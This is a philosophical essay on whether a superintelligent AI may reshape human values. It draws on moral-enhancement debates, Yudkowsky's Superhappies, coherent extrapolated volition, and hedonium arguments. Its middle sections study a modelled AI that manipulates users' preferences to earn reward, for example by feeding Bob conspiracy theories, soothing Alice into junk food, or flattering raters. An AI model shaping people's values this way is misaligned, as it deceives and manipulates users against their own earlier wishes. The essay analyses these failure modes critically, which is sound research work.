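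But this is like the barista's coffee, on the scale of a city's water supply. People can't stop or redirect a change they don't know about, so the programme fails Ammann's test completely. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. If the drug made people docile as well as kind, they wouldn't know there was anything to look for, and those best placed to tell them would have a reason to keep quiet.

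John Harris objected to the whole project in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), quoting Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thought there is no virtue in doing what one has to do, and that a drug that made wrongdoing impossible would remove the freedom that gives good conduct its value. He preferred to make people better by improving their reasoning and education.

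Persson and Savulescu replied that a very kind person, who would never consider murder, is no less free than someone who finds it tempting. They also imagined a God Machine, a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and intervenes only when someone is about to do something gravely wrong. If a man decides to kill, the machine changes his intention, and he believes that he changed his own mind. Anyone who never forms such an intention lives exactly as before. Frankfurt had argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible for a choice even if someone else would have prevented any other choice, as long as that other person never had to intervene. On that view, the machine does not affect most people's freedom.

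Persson and Savulescu's proposal would alter the would-be murderer's mind, and he may deserve little sympathy. But police already stop murderers by force without altering their minds, and a superintelligence could presumably do the same by protecting the victim or jamming the gun. Persson and Savulescu's case depends on people being in danger. If a superintelligence already keeps everyone safe, there is much less reason to alter anyone's character against their will. The argument would be much stronger if altering minds were the only way to keep people safe.

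### Raising children

Defenders of compulsory enhancement often point out that parents and teachers spend years instilling values in children, who can't consent to it. Few people think it is illegitimate for a mother to teach her son to share his toys. It would be cruel to leave him without any values until he was old enough to choose some, and he would already need some values to make that choice.

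Mele's examples help show what parents may not do. Mickey is a very nice little boy and Mike is a little rascal. While Mike sleeps, manipulators replace his values with copies of Mickey's, and the next day he is kind to a playmate. Mele is strongly disinclined to give Mike credit for this. The philosopher Michael McKenna disagrees about small children like these. He thinks their starting values are a matter of luck, whether implanted or not, because they don't control them either way, so how they got them shouldn't affect whether they are slightly responsible for what they do.

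Mele replies by reversing the example. If manipulators give Mickey the rascal's values and he gleefully does something nasty, it seems unfair to blame him. Mickey wasn't yet fully responsible for anything, but he had played a modest part in making himself nice by learning from the consequences of what he did and adjusting his behaviour. Most children seem to have done this by the time they can talk. A child whose father tells stories about sharing can argue, sulk or point out that his father doesn't share either, whereas the manipulators give Mike nothing to argue with.

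Ordinary upbringing is also a rather weak influence on what children value. The cellist's father could take her to lessons, but he couldn't make her love them, and she could have quit at fifteen. Most children have several adults in their lives who disagree with each other, and they eventually leave home. Most parenting can therefore be legitimate on Ammann's account if the standard for self-determination rises as the child becomes capable of it. It would be illegitimate for a parent to use a perfect technique for producing a musician, even a happy one.

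The comparison doesn't give a superintelligence general permission to treat adults as parents treat children. Parents may decide for a child because she can't yet decide for herself, and they are supposed to help her become able to. The cellist has long been able to decide for herself. She may seem like a toddler compared with a superintelligence, but so does everyone else. If a large enough gap in intelligence justified overriding people, it would justify overriding everyone permanently, because the gap would never close.

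### The Superhappies

Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) imagines humans being coerced by others who mean well. A human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own young, who are conscious and suffer horribly, and regard this as the essence of morality. The humans are appalled and want to stop them. The Superhappies have eliminated their own pain and live in pleasure and sympathy for one another. They are appalled both by the Babyeaters and by the humans, who let themselves and their children suffer although they could learn to prevent it.

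The Superhappies are far more powerful than the other two species and propose a compromise. The Babyeaters will eat only young that haven't yet become conscious. Humans will lose physical pain and some of their emotional pain. To be fair, the Superhappies will also take on some of the others' values, including a wish to eat unconscious young. They intend to impose the compromise even if the others refuse. Yudkowsky wrote two endings, one in which the humans submit and another in which they blow up the star of an inhabited system to cut the Superhappies off from the rest of humanity.

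On Frankfurt's view, little would be wrong with the altered humans, because they would be wholehearted about their painless lives and responsible for how they lived them. On Ammann's view, the change is plainly illegitimate, because the humans have no way to stop it short of mass killing. The Superhappies' willingness to change too doesn't help, because they are the only ones who choose their own alteration.

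The humans' position is harder to defend than it looks, because they were ready to use force on the Babyeaters. They can reply that the Babyeaters were torturing others, whereas human adults who keep their pain harm only themselves. But human children also suffer, and they didn't choose to live with pain. A Superhappy could fairly ask why parents may refuse to have that pain removed.

Whether the Superhappies can legitimately change what someone values depends on what else they could do. Saving the Babyeaters' young requires stopping the adults from eating them, but a Superhappy could spare a human child the agony of a broken leg just by offering the family a perfect painkiller, which most parents would gladly accept. It could then offer human adults a permanent version and let them decide. Many would probably accept, and others would want to keep some of their pain, such as grief for someone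 they had loved. The Superhappies could prevent most of the suffering that troubles them without forcing anybody to change, but they would have to give up the certainty that everyone would eventually agree with them.

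## Can an AI serve human values if it also shapes them?

The Superhappies announce what they mean to do to people, but a superintelligence might change people's values just as thoroughly without announcing it, because of how its makers worded its goal.

Nobody can write down everything that people care about, so many researchers would prefer to tell an AI to learn what people value and then satisfy that. This lets the AI correct its early misunderstandings. But if the goal also includes whatever people come to value later, the AI can achieve it either by changing the world to suit people or by changing what they value so that the world already suits them.

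Suppose a superintelligence has this goal for the cellist. She wants to play the Bach suites as she hears them in her head, and it calculates that years of teaching might not get her there. It also finds that praising her for playing simple dances makes her fonder of them, so it praises her for this more often. A year later she prefers the dances and plays them to her complete satisfaction. The AI checks her values again, finds that it is now satisfying them much better, and does more of the same. Each time, she wants something a little easier to supply, and the easiest thing may be direct stimulation of her brain's pleasure circuits.

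An agent that protects its own goals can still do this. Gandhi refuses the pill because it would change what he is trying to achieve, but the AI changes only what the cellist is trying to achieve. Its own goal is still to satisfy her values, whatever they are. Similarly, a woman who aims to wear the latest fashion can replace her wardrobe every spring without changing her aim. If she also edited an influential magazine, she could save money by declaring last year's clothes back in fashion.

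An AI can change someone's values without intending to manipulate them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant had been rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health worked better than constantly encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly and feeling truly content, though the earlier Alice might have been horrified.

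### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues model the loop mathematically. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of a machine that acts to collect reward. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. The machine looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward. The reward function stays the same throughout.

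In their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, the person can change too. She is always in some cognitive state θ, which includes anything that affects how she rates the AI's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition rule

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that action a will take the world from state s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. Her preferences are therefore among the things that the AI's actions affect. If R_θ and R_θ′ recommend different policies, someone has to decide which of them counts, and the model leaves that open.

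Their simplest example has two cognitive states. Bob is either his ordinary self or a conspiracy theorist. At every step, the AI can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer or keeps him one, or it can do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary self. The two Bobs rate these actions as follows:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
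| Believing Bob | −100 | 100 |

Each Bob's ratings also cover times when he is in the other state. Ordinary Bob doesn't want the AI to show him this material even if he becomes a believer, and believing Bob wants the AI to show it even if he stops believing.

Suppose Bob starts as his ordinary self and the AI acts three times. If it always does nothing, he stays ordinary and the total is 10 + 10 + 10 = 30, whichever of his preferences the AI goes by. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, he is ordinary at the first step and a believer from then on. If the AI goes by his current preferences at each step, the total is then −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

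| Preferences used to score all three steps | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 30 | −300 | Do nothing |
| Current at each step | 30 | 100 | Convert Bob |
| Final | 30 | 300 | Convert Bob |

Under current preferences, the AI has to plan at least three steps ahead for converting Bob to be worthwhile. Over two steps, conversion scores 0 and doing nothing scores 20. Over H steps, conversion scores −100 + 100(H − 1) and doing nothing scores 10H, so conversion's advantage grows with each step after the second. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple class of cases in which the person can't change back. If the new preferences allow a higher average reward in the long run, an AI that maximises current ratings will change the person's preferences, provided that it plans far enough ahead, because the loss happens once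 and the gain recurs. Under final preferences, conversion is worthwhile even over a single step, since it scores 100 and doing nothing scores 10.

Today's training methods resemble the two rules that convert Bob. Some recommender systems learn which videos or posts to show a user from what he clicks on, so they roughly follow his current preferences. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of answers they have already read, which is closer to using final preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training on such ratings helps to explain why chatbots flatter people. The comparison with Bob is loose, since reading a flattering answer hardly changes who a person is.

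The numbers in Bob's case also fit a case where it seems less obvious that initial preferences should decide the matter. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which gives her energy, or leave her alone. Tired Diana rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Energised Diana rates being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, and would want nudges even when tired. Any rule based only on the ratings has to treat Bob and Diana alike, so a rule that protects Bob's initial preferences also requires the trainer to leave Diana alone.

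Bob's new beliefs are false and Diana's new energy is good for her, but the model includes neither fact. Carroll and colleagues accept that one could add such facts, but doubt that anyone could list everything relevant in advance for a system that influences people's hobbies, travel and politics all at once.

Defending the use of current preferences with more extreme ratings brings back the problem of the very enthusiastic new self. If ordinary Bob dreads becoming a believer, he could rate it at −10,000, and doing nothing would then win. But believing Bob could reply by raising his own rating to a million, and the two Bobs have no neutral way to settle whose rating is sincere.

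### Using the values people had first

One obvious remedy is to record people's values before the AI can influence them and then serve those. This protects Bob if he is his ordinary self when the recording happens. If he already believes in conspiracy theories by then, the AI will feed them to him for ever and work to remove any doubts he develops. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Value lock-in is the same problem on the scale of a society. For example, an AI built on this principle in 1750 might still be protecting the slave trade.

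Old values also become less useful as the world changes. People in the 2020s have opinions about uploading minds and redesigning children, but hardly any of them have experience of either. Those opinions would probably look naive to people who had lived with both for a century.

An AI that serves only a person's initial values may still change them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant encourages him until he becomes one, and he then finds that he hates it. He now rates every further day of poetry at −10, but the assistant still serves his original values and keeps urging him to write. An AI that keeps serving someone's original wishes after they have changed can therefore be as unkind as one that ignores those wishes from the start.

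Averaging values over time is a gentler remedy, but it mostly delays the change in the values the AI serves. If the AI serves the average of what people have valued over the past fifty years, and its influence moves their values by one unit a year, the average lags about 25 units behind but moves at the same speed. A much longer period would make the average harder to shift. The longest possible period would include everybody who has ever lived, which would give the living roughly 7% of the say. Most of the rest lived before modern science, and many left no record of what they wanted.

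The AI could also serve the values people would have had if it had never existed. This would let people grow up and change their minds, but once a superintelligence is running the hospitals and teaching the children, nobody can say what the same society would have been like without it. A society that had banned superintelligence would differ in other ways too, since its people would probably be unusually cautious. This rule would also discard any improvement in people's values that they owed to the AI, such as a love of music it had taught them.

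### What would people want if they were wiser?

The most ambitious answer is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI serve what a wiser humanity would want. In his illustration, someone who wants a diamond chooses box A because she wrongly guesses that the diamond is there. It is in box B, so in a clear sense she wants box B, and an AI that served her volition would give her that box. Yudkowsky's full definition of CEV also includes what we would want if we "were more the people we wished we were".

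The boxes are an easy case because more knowledge changes only her beliefs. Suppose the cellist refuses Offer A because she thinks all mathematicians are lonely. Correcting this mistake would be like telling her where the diamond is. But CEV also depends on what she would want if she thought faster, and Offer A would turn her into roughly that faster thinker. To find out whether she would want the upgrade on reflection, the AI has to imagine an upgraded cellist and work out whether she would approve. If the imagined cellist has lost her faith in the upgrade process, her approval has the same weakness as the real cellist's gratitude after an upgrade.

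The answer may also depend on the order of the experiences the AI imagines. Suppose it extrapolates the cellist's values by imagining that she spends ten years studying sceptical philosophy and then ten years in a convent. The philosophy may keep her from ever really taking to the convent. If she enters the convent first, she may later read the sceptics with interest and keep her faith. These two versions of her want different lives, even though they know the same things and have thought for the same length of time.

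Yudkowsky foresaw that different extrapolations of people's values might disagree. He proposed that the AI act only where they converge, and that it extrapolate in the way people would wish. The first condition is sensible, but it gives the AI little guidance if the extrapolations diverge on most important questions. The second uses people's present wishes to choose the method, so a devout community and a sceptical one may ask for different methods and each have its existing views confirmed.

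CEV also imagines people growing up farther together, which is even harder to calculate because the AI has to predict how a whole culture would develop. Small errors may grow quickly. If they doubled every five years, an error of 0.1% would reach about 100% after fifty years, and starting with a thousand times more precision would delay this by only another fifty years. The imagined culture would presumably have its own superintelligences, whose discoveries nobody can predict without making them first. The AI might be able to describe a range of possible futures, but it would then need a way to choose between them or average them.

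Carroll and colleagues class CEV as a privileged reward, meaning that it uses one set of preferences, θ*, to evaluate everything. They don't object to this if someone has picked a good θ*, but picking it is the original problem. Serving θ* can also make living people miserable, as serving the young Derek did. A wiser version of the cellist might think it best for her to give up the concerts she loves, and the real cellist would have to live without them.

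CEV has two advantages over simply recording people's values. Yudkowsky meant it only as an initial arrangement, so if the extrapolated people wanted a different one, the AI would adopt that instead. And if the AI extrapolates from people as they were before it began to act, it gains nothing by flattering people now. CEV loses this advantage if the AI keeps restarting the extrapolation from whatever people have since become, because the AI can then influence the starting point.

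### Could we forbid the AI to influence anyone?

Carroll and colleagues define an AI as influencing someone if it makes any course her cognitive states might take more or less likely than if the AI had done nothing. A ban on influence in this sense would rule out curing the cellist's arthritis, because that would make her more ambitious, and teaching her daughter to read, because that would give the girl interests she wouldn't otherwise have had. Even chess programs have unintentionally changed how people feel about chess. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues work through, the ban permits only inaction.

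Another idea is to make the AI short-sighted. If it optimizes only for the next step, it won't spend a year changing the cellist's tastes to get later rewards. But this encourages manipulation that works immediately. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose a misleading headline because it gets a click, even though it disappoints the reader later. A system that planned further ahead would avoid that headline, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

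Carroll and colleagues then propose their own rule, ParetoUD. The AI may adopt a policy only if every one of the person's possible selves rates it at least as highly as inaction. From the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for any self without making things worse for another. This allows some influence, but in Bob's case only inaction passes, because each time the AI shows him a conspiracy theory, ordinary Bob's total falls by 110 compared with doing nothing. Diana stays on the couch for the same reason. In the cellist's case, Offer A fails because her old self rates it below staying as she is.

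Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and conclude that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They remain mildly hopeful, because people manage to help friends and children whose preferences are changing without first agreeing on a theory of how to do it. But a superintelligence that made a mistake in helping people could influence them far more skillfully than a friend could, and could affect millions of them at once.

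In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) think that this caution gives up too much. They regard influence as natural and unavoidable, so they want designers to govern it rather than try to eliminate it. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, a sense of identity, and general values such as security or kindness. They also model a person's beliefs separately from her preferences. The AI tries to improve her well-being over the whole course of events, but only within certain constraints.

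One constraint is inner coherence, which limits how much the layers may conflict. A father who takes a second job to support his family may end up never seeing them, and a good assistant would help him notice this. A second constraint is reflective endorsement, which limits how dissatisfied the person may be when she looks back at the end.

Neither constraint stops the loop, though both seem reasonable for ordinary assistants. The first favours people whose wants, goals and values all agree, and a thorough enough rewriting of the cellist would produce such a person. After Offer C, she loves carving at every level and has no regrets. The second uses a person's final preferences, and that rule converts Bob after a single step. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit manipulation and keep people's beliefs grounded in evidence, and most of the protection would have to come from these further constraints.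 Keeping beliefs accurate would help Bob, but the cellist turned carver may have no false beliefs to correct.

### Small steps that everyone approves of

Even if engineers solved all this, people's values might still drift. Suppose the AI never manipulates anyone and changes people only when they ask. They might first remove their tendency to despise outsiders, which most of us would welcome. Their gentler children might decide that competitiveness is ugly and remove that too, and their grandchildren might make further changes. Each generation might reflect carefully and approve of the next step, yet the series could lead to values that none of the early generations would accept, even after making every effort to understand them. One writer who has argued for this fear at length puts the chance of such an outcome at roughly 50%. That is a personal guess, but the possibility is hard to dismiss.

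Human nature has so far limited how far fashions in values can go. Suppose a society decides, for no good reason, that everyone should love blue cheese. At present, many people would still dislike it, and the fashion would pass. With good enough genetic engineering, they could make themselves love it and pass the taste on to their children. The same could happen with loyalty, or with how far people's sympathy extends, and no natural inclination would be left to reverse the change.

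A simple model shows how far values can drift if nothing pulls them back. It treats people's values as a point in a space with very many dimensions, one for how much they care about each thing. Each generation moves the point one unit in a random direction. After n generations, its typical distance from the start is √n, so it is about 3 units away after nine generations and 10 after a hundred. If people accept values up to 3 units from their own, every generation approves of its own step, but the founders would reject the values of almost every generation after the first nine or ten. The point would often return to its start if there were only one dimension, but with very many it hardly ever does.

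Now add a pull towards the starting point, so that each generation keeps only a share k of the accumulated difference before taking its own step. If d is the typical distance, it settles where

d² = k²d² + 1

If k is 0.9, d settles at about 2.3, so the founders would normally still find their descendants acceptable, even after a million years. If k is 1, nothing pulls values back and they drift without limit. If k is 0, every generation starts again from the founders' values, which is close to lock-in. Real values don't change at random, and nobody knows how to measure them in units. Still, judging by the model, quite a weak pull might be enough to keep descendants acceptable to the founders.

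Engineers could limit drift in values by having the AI count distance from earlier values against any change. They might also anchor values to the tastes that evolution gave nearly everyone, such as a liking for happy children and gardens. Either way, someone has to choose how strong the anchor is and which values it favors. People who think humans evolved to be too tribal wouldn't want it to include tribalism.

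In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala worries that change will go in a bad direction. He describes a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a new dish, and kept repeating this. The strands no longer had to infect anything or build a protein coat, so those that shed the unnecessary parts copied themselves faster and took over. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units of genetic code to 220.

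Sotala thinks that technology could change people's present nature by removing the constraints that make it useful. For example, someone might have a bad day and adjust her brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss would then seem a little less repellent, so she might adjust her brain again. Others may give up humour or friendship to work faster, and anyone who refuses may lose out to those who gave them up.

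Competition of that kind should be weaker after a good singularity, because nobody will have to outwork a rival to eat. Bostrom has suggested that a single authority at the highest level could control it, though Sotala doubts this would work. But an AI caught in the loop could apply a similar pressure by itself. Its goal selects only for satisfaction, as Spiegelman's dishes selected only for speed of copying. Any trait that makes the cellist harder to satisfy, such as her high standards, would be at risk, much as the virus's protein coat was.

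### Would a capable AI let this happen?

Some people think the danger rests on a confusion between ends and means. A man might want all human beings to flourish but believe that people of another race are not fully human. If he gets to know some of them and realises he was wrong, he starts to care about their welfare because he has learned that his terminal value covers them, not because that value has changed. On this view, facts never change terminal values, so most of what we call moral progress was a change of beliefs. An AI could then lock in people's terminal values straight away and let everything else improve as they learned more.

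This is right about an ideal agent with a utility function and separate beliefs. It is less convincing about people, whose terminal values change when they fall in love or grow old, even if they learn no new facts. Gene editing could also change people's values without teaching them anything. And since people can't list their terminal values reliably, an AI that locked them in immediately might preserve some prejudices and leave out things that mattered.

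A more careful version would fix only a person's values about how her other values may change, much as a constitution can leave most laws open but specify how to amend them. This seems better than fixing all her values, but the amendment procedure has to be good. If it requires only her approval at each step, she could still end up with values she would have rejected at the start, as Gandhi could by taking his hundred small pills.

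Another natural objection is that a superintelligence would notice this loop, since people can, and could surely do better than let the future become senseless. At the very least, it could cure most diseases, make the world far better by present standards, prevent anyone from building another superintelligence and then switch itself off, which would already be better than many of the outcomes people fear.

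Such an AI could certainly prevent drift, but whether it had any reason to would depend on its goal. If the goal is to satisfy whatever people want at the time, a future full of strange people who get exactly what they want is a complete success. An AI that objected on behalf of people in the 2020s would be giving their values special authority, and it would then face the difficulties of lock-in. Its foresight would be most useful before it had changed people much, when it could explain that its goal left open whether to prevent drift and ask what they wanted it to do, though they would still have to decide.

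Perhaps later people are entitled to differ from us. A commenter on *Technology will destroy human nature* suggests that what we evolve into may seem much better to the people of that time, and asks, "Who's to say we should privilege the present?" A Roman senator whose wealth depended on slaves would probably have found modern values outrageous, and hardly anyone thinks we should have deferred to him. Our descendants may know things about how to live that we don't, and it would be arrogant to forbid them to act on that knowledge.

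This reply is strongest if later people arrive at their values by living and arguing with one another, and weaker if an AI chose those values because they were easy to satisfy. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because we owe many of our own values to fashion and advertising. But a superintelligence might be able to influence all of humanity and redesign people themselves, which no advertiser has ever been able to do.

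If people are entitled to change, stopping them can also wrong them. Ammann argues that a society that stopped its members from pursuing new values would deny them the freedom to shape their own lives. She draws on John Stuart Mill's point that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should protect their ability to change their minds.

An AI could take away this freedom without forbidding anything. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it value collapse when people express a rich value as a simple measure and then attend only to the measure. For example, a student who loves ideas starts to care about her grades and eventually stops noticing ideas that won't be in the exam. Ammann expects advanced AI to make this worse. A manager reading job applications may come across an odd candidate and realise that she has been looking for the wrong qualities. If an AI filters the applications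 by her existing criteria, it will reject that candidate before she sees his application.

Ammann also imagines George, who asks his AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If it considers only what he already values, it may suggest hobbies that suit him perfectly but never one he might have grown to love. To leave him room to change, it has to show him some hobbies that don't appeal to him yet, and which ones it shows will influence what he becomes. It could pick a few of them at random so that it couldn't favour the ones that would make him easiest to please.

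## Why do some hold that turning matter into pure pleasure would be best?

A strict hedonist would think the best hobby George's assistant could pick for him is the one he would enjoy most, whether or not it appeals to him now. A hedonist also wouldn't object in principle if the cellist's AI replaced Bach with direct brain stimulation, as long as this kept feeling better than music. Some people take this reasoning much further and conclude that a superintelligence ought to turn all the matter it can reach into hedonium.

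Their argument has four premises:

1. Only pleasure is good in itself, and only pain is bad in itself.
2. Amounts of pleasure and pain add up across minds, so the best world is the one with the greatest total of pleasure minus pain.
3. Some arrangement of matter produces more pleasure per unit of energy than any other.
4. That arrangement need not be a person, or live anything we would call a life.

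If all four premises are true, people and their gardens use matter and energy that could produce more pleasure in another form, and the best future is one where they are converted to that form. The third premise is fairly safe, because some possible design must be at least as efficient as all the others. The fourth is a reasonable guess about engineering. Evolution shaped the human brain to keep a body alive long enough to have children, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the brain were also the most efficient source of pleasure. Most of the dispute is about the first two premises.

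### Pleasure per watt

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. The other figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a human-like mind on 20 watts enjoys one unit of pleasure per second, and that a much simpler system enjoys the same amount on a thousandth of the power, 0.02 watts. With 20 megawatts to spend, a superintelligence could run either

20,000,000 / 20 = 1 million human-like minds, or

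20,000,000 / 0.02 = 1 billion simple systems.

The minds produce a million units per second and the systems a billion. Keeping one person therefore means giving up a thousand systems, and by this reasoning, using the electricity on her is justified only if she is at least a thousand times as happy as one system.

The conclusion holds even if the figures are far off. If each system felt only a hundredth as much pleasure as assumed, the systems would still produce ten times as much as the human-like minds. A hedonist who goes by expected totals would get the same result if there were only a 1% chance that the systems feel anything at all. That chance would have to fall below 0.1% before the human-like minds had the higher expected total.

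*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers what a calculation like this might select. A designer could simulate a man who is about to propose, add the experience of hearing his girlfriend say yes, and run those few seconds on a loop, which takes much less computation than simulating the relationship. Giving simulated people company may also take more computation. If each of 1,000 people has to keep a mental picture of all the others, that makes 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 pictures, whereas 1,000 castaways on separate islands need none. The most efficient option might be a single moment in the life of an excitable butterfly sipping nectar, repeated everywhere. The essay argues that many people who hope for a future full of pleasure are really picturing a future full of happy lives, which the four premises do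 not guarantee.

### Can people see that pleasure is good?

The best support for the first premise comes from what pleasure is like. Rawlette (2023), in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, imagines a scientist listing all the qualities in human experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities remain that can be described only as good and bad. Rawlette thinks that feeling good in this way is what "good in itself" means, and that someone who had never felt pleasure or pain would not understand the phrase. If she is right, people observe what is good much as they observe what is yellow. She accepts that a torturer's pleasure is then as good in itself as the equal pleasure of someone nursing an injured bird. On this view, enjoying torture is terrible because of the harm that such a person does.

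This shows at most that pleasure is good. In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Sinhababu tries to show that nothing else is. People disagree so widely about morality that many of their moral beliefs must be false, so their usual ways of forming those beliefs are unreliable. But introspection is a reliable way to learn what an experience is like. People learn through it that sounds have volume, and Sinhababu thinks they also learn that pleasure is good. If no other source of moral belief is reliable, the only moral belief they are entitled to keep is that pleasure is good.

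But philosophers who look inward disagree about whether they find goodness there, so the argument from disagreement may count against hedonism too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also objects that if the value of pleasure is something beyond the pleasure itself, being directly acquainted with the pleasure doesn't acquaint anyone with its value. Rawlette avoids this by defining the two as identical, but a critic can accept her definition and still ask why anyone should pursue only what is "good" in that sense. A person may enjoy pleasure as much as anybody does and still prefer a short life among her friends to working hard for a million years of bliss. It is hard to see how examining the feeling more closely could show that she is mistaken.

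Rawlette also defends the second premise. To someone in pain, it seems that anyone who could stop it has a reason to, not just her. Nothing in the feeling picks out a particular person who must act. And if a person is just a web of connected experiences, as Parfit thought, she has no very deep reason to care more about preventing her own future pain than a stranger's. These arguments are more persuasive about pain than about pleasure, because someone in agony has a claim on passers-by, while an uninhabited planet has nobody with a claim to the pleasure its rocks could produce.

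### Are other values just mistakes?

Most people who picture hedonium don't want it. One defence, written for these people, argues that hedonium would give them what they already want, without claiming that pleasure is objectively good. It compares them to Jack, who can take a large pile of $1 bills or a smaller pile of $100 bills but is too far away to read the numbers. He takes the large pile because, in his experience, bigger piles are worth more. According to this defence, people who dislike hedonium make the same kind of mistake by confusing happiness with things that usually accompany it, such as variety and being human.

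Five seconds on a beach followed by five at a waterfall may sound better than ten on the beach, even if every second is equally pleasant. A defender of hedonium suspects that anyone who prefers the change of scene is imagining a little thrill when it happens, and so hasn't kept the pleasure equal. The defender then compares an ordinary, fairly happy American life with an equally long one spent in a chair, facing a blank wall in the greatest possible bliss. On this view, someone who no longer confuses variety with happiness should choose the chair. The choice should stay the same if a conscious machine replaces the person in the chair, and then if such machines fill the universe.

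This may well explain the waterfall. But Jack would admit his mistake as soon as someone read him the numbers on the bills, whereas many people can accept all the story's assumptions about the chair and still want the ordinary life. The defender also argues that conscious experiences describe reality completely, but it doesn't follow, as the defender claims, that the value of a future must be the sum of the values of the experiences in it. The notes of a Bach suite completely determine how good it is, but nobody could work out how good by adding up the merits of the separate notes. Variety could likewise matter because of how experiences fit together.

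The philosopher Roger Crisp explains the rival values away more carefully in a workshop paper, *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003). He was mainly answering the experience machine objection, which imagines a device that gives people perfect but unreal lives. He suggests that early humans who were good at hunting won food and status, so people came to prize achievement because others rewarded it. Achievement also looks less important from a wider perspective. If everyone were as clever as Einstein, doing physics at his level might not seem very valuable, but a pleasant afternoon would still be pleasant. Crisp then describes a woman who writes a great novel and makes scientific discoveries but takes no pleasure in anything she does or is, and whose life hardly seems good for her.

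Crisp acknowledges that evolution also explains why people like pleasure, but he thinks pleasure's value depends less on what others happen to admire. The joyless novelist is probably his best example, but her case shows only that a good life needs some pleasure, which doesn't imply that pure pleasure would be best.

### Shockwaves and gradients

Some of those who care most about happiness would prefer a different future. The philosopher David Pearce has argued since 1995 for using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce (2019) contrasts two ways of going further. In a utilitronium shockwave, self-copying probes spread hedonium through the universe at nearly the speed of light. With gradients of bliss, minds still have projects, memories and changing moods, but even their lowest moods are far better than anything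 people feel now.

In a conversation that Raal (2025) published as *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, Pearce rated present human moods from −10 to +10 and imagined engineered people whose moods ranged from +70 to +100. This would be a better version of Offer B. The cellist would feel +70 when she played a phrase badly and +100 when she played it as she had imagined it, so she would still have a reason to practise.

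Pearce gives two practical arguments for keeping the ups and downs. The first is that intelligence depends on registering that some things are going worse than others, so a mind that always felt equally wonderful would learn nothing from its mistakes. The second is that someone has to look after the universe. These arguments give a strict hedonist good reason to want gradients of bliss for a long time, but they no longer apply if machines without feelings can do the maintenance. Using the invented power figures, a gradient mind that averages +85 on 20 watts produces 4.25 points per watt, while hedonium at a constant +100 on 0.02 watts produces 5,000, nearly 1,200 times as much.

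Pearce suspects that people dislike the shockwave largely because they expect to lose themselves in it. He points out that hardly anyone complains about losing their sense of identity during an orgasm, or wishes the orgasm were shorter. This is true, but people expect their sense of identity to return soon afterwards.

He also rejects the second premise as it stands, because he is a negative utilitarian, meaning he gives priority to reducing suffering. He told Raal about a genie who offers to make one person's pleasure grow faster than exponentially if another person's suffering grows exponentially. Suppose, for example, that the pleasure after n steps is nⁿ and the suffering is 2ⁿ. After ten steps, the first person has 10 billion units of pleasure and the second has 1,024 units of suffering. If we simply subtract the suffering from the pleasure, the bargain is excellent and keeps getting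 better. Pearce calls it obscene, and most people would probably agree.

Pearce's own position is no more comfortable. He admits that he would press a hypothetical switch to end all suffering, even though critics think this would destroy the world. Yet when Raal said he would choose the shockwave over a universe without life, Pearce agreed. He would prefer to avoid both and let a blissful civilisation continue, surrounded by hedonium.

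### A mollusc and two oysters

Philosophers doubted the value of pure pleasure long before anyone thought of manufacturing it. In Plato's *Philebus*, Protarchus says he would gladly spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures. Socrates asks him to imagine doing so without any intelligence. He would not remember past enjoyment, could not work out that more was coming, and would have no true opinion that he was enjoying himself now. Socrates says this would be the life of a mollusc, and Protarchus has no reply.

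A hedonist can reply that fond memories and looking forward to things are themselves pleasures, so Socrates has made the life sound bad partly by leaving pleasures out. Engineers can include them if they give enough pleasure for the energy they use. His objection that one wouldn't know one was enjoying oneself is harder to answer, since it isn't obvious that anything could be in bliss without being aware of it. If some awareness is necessary, hedonium will have to include it. That would take more energy, perhaps a lot more, but the hedonist's reason for turning matter into pleasure would be the same.

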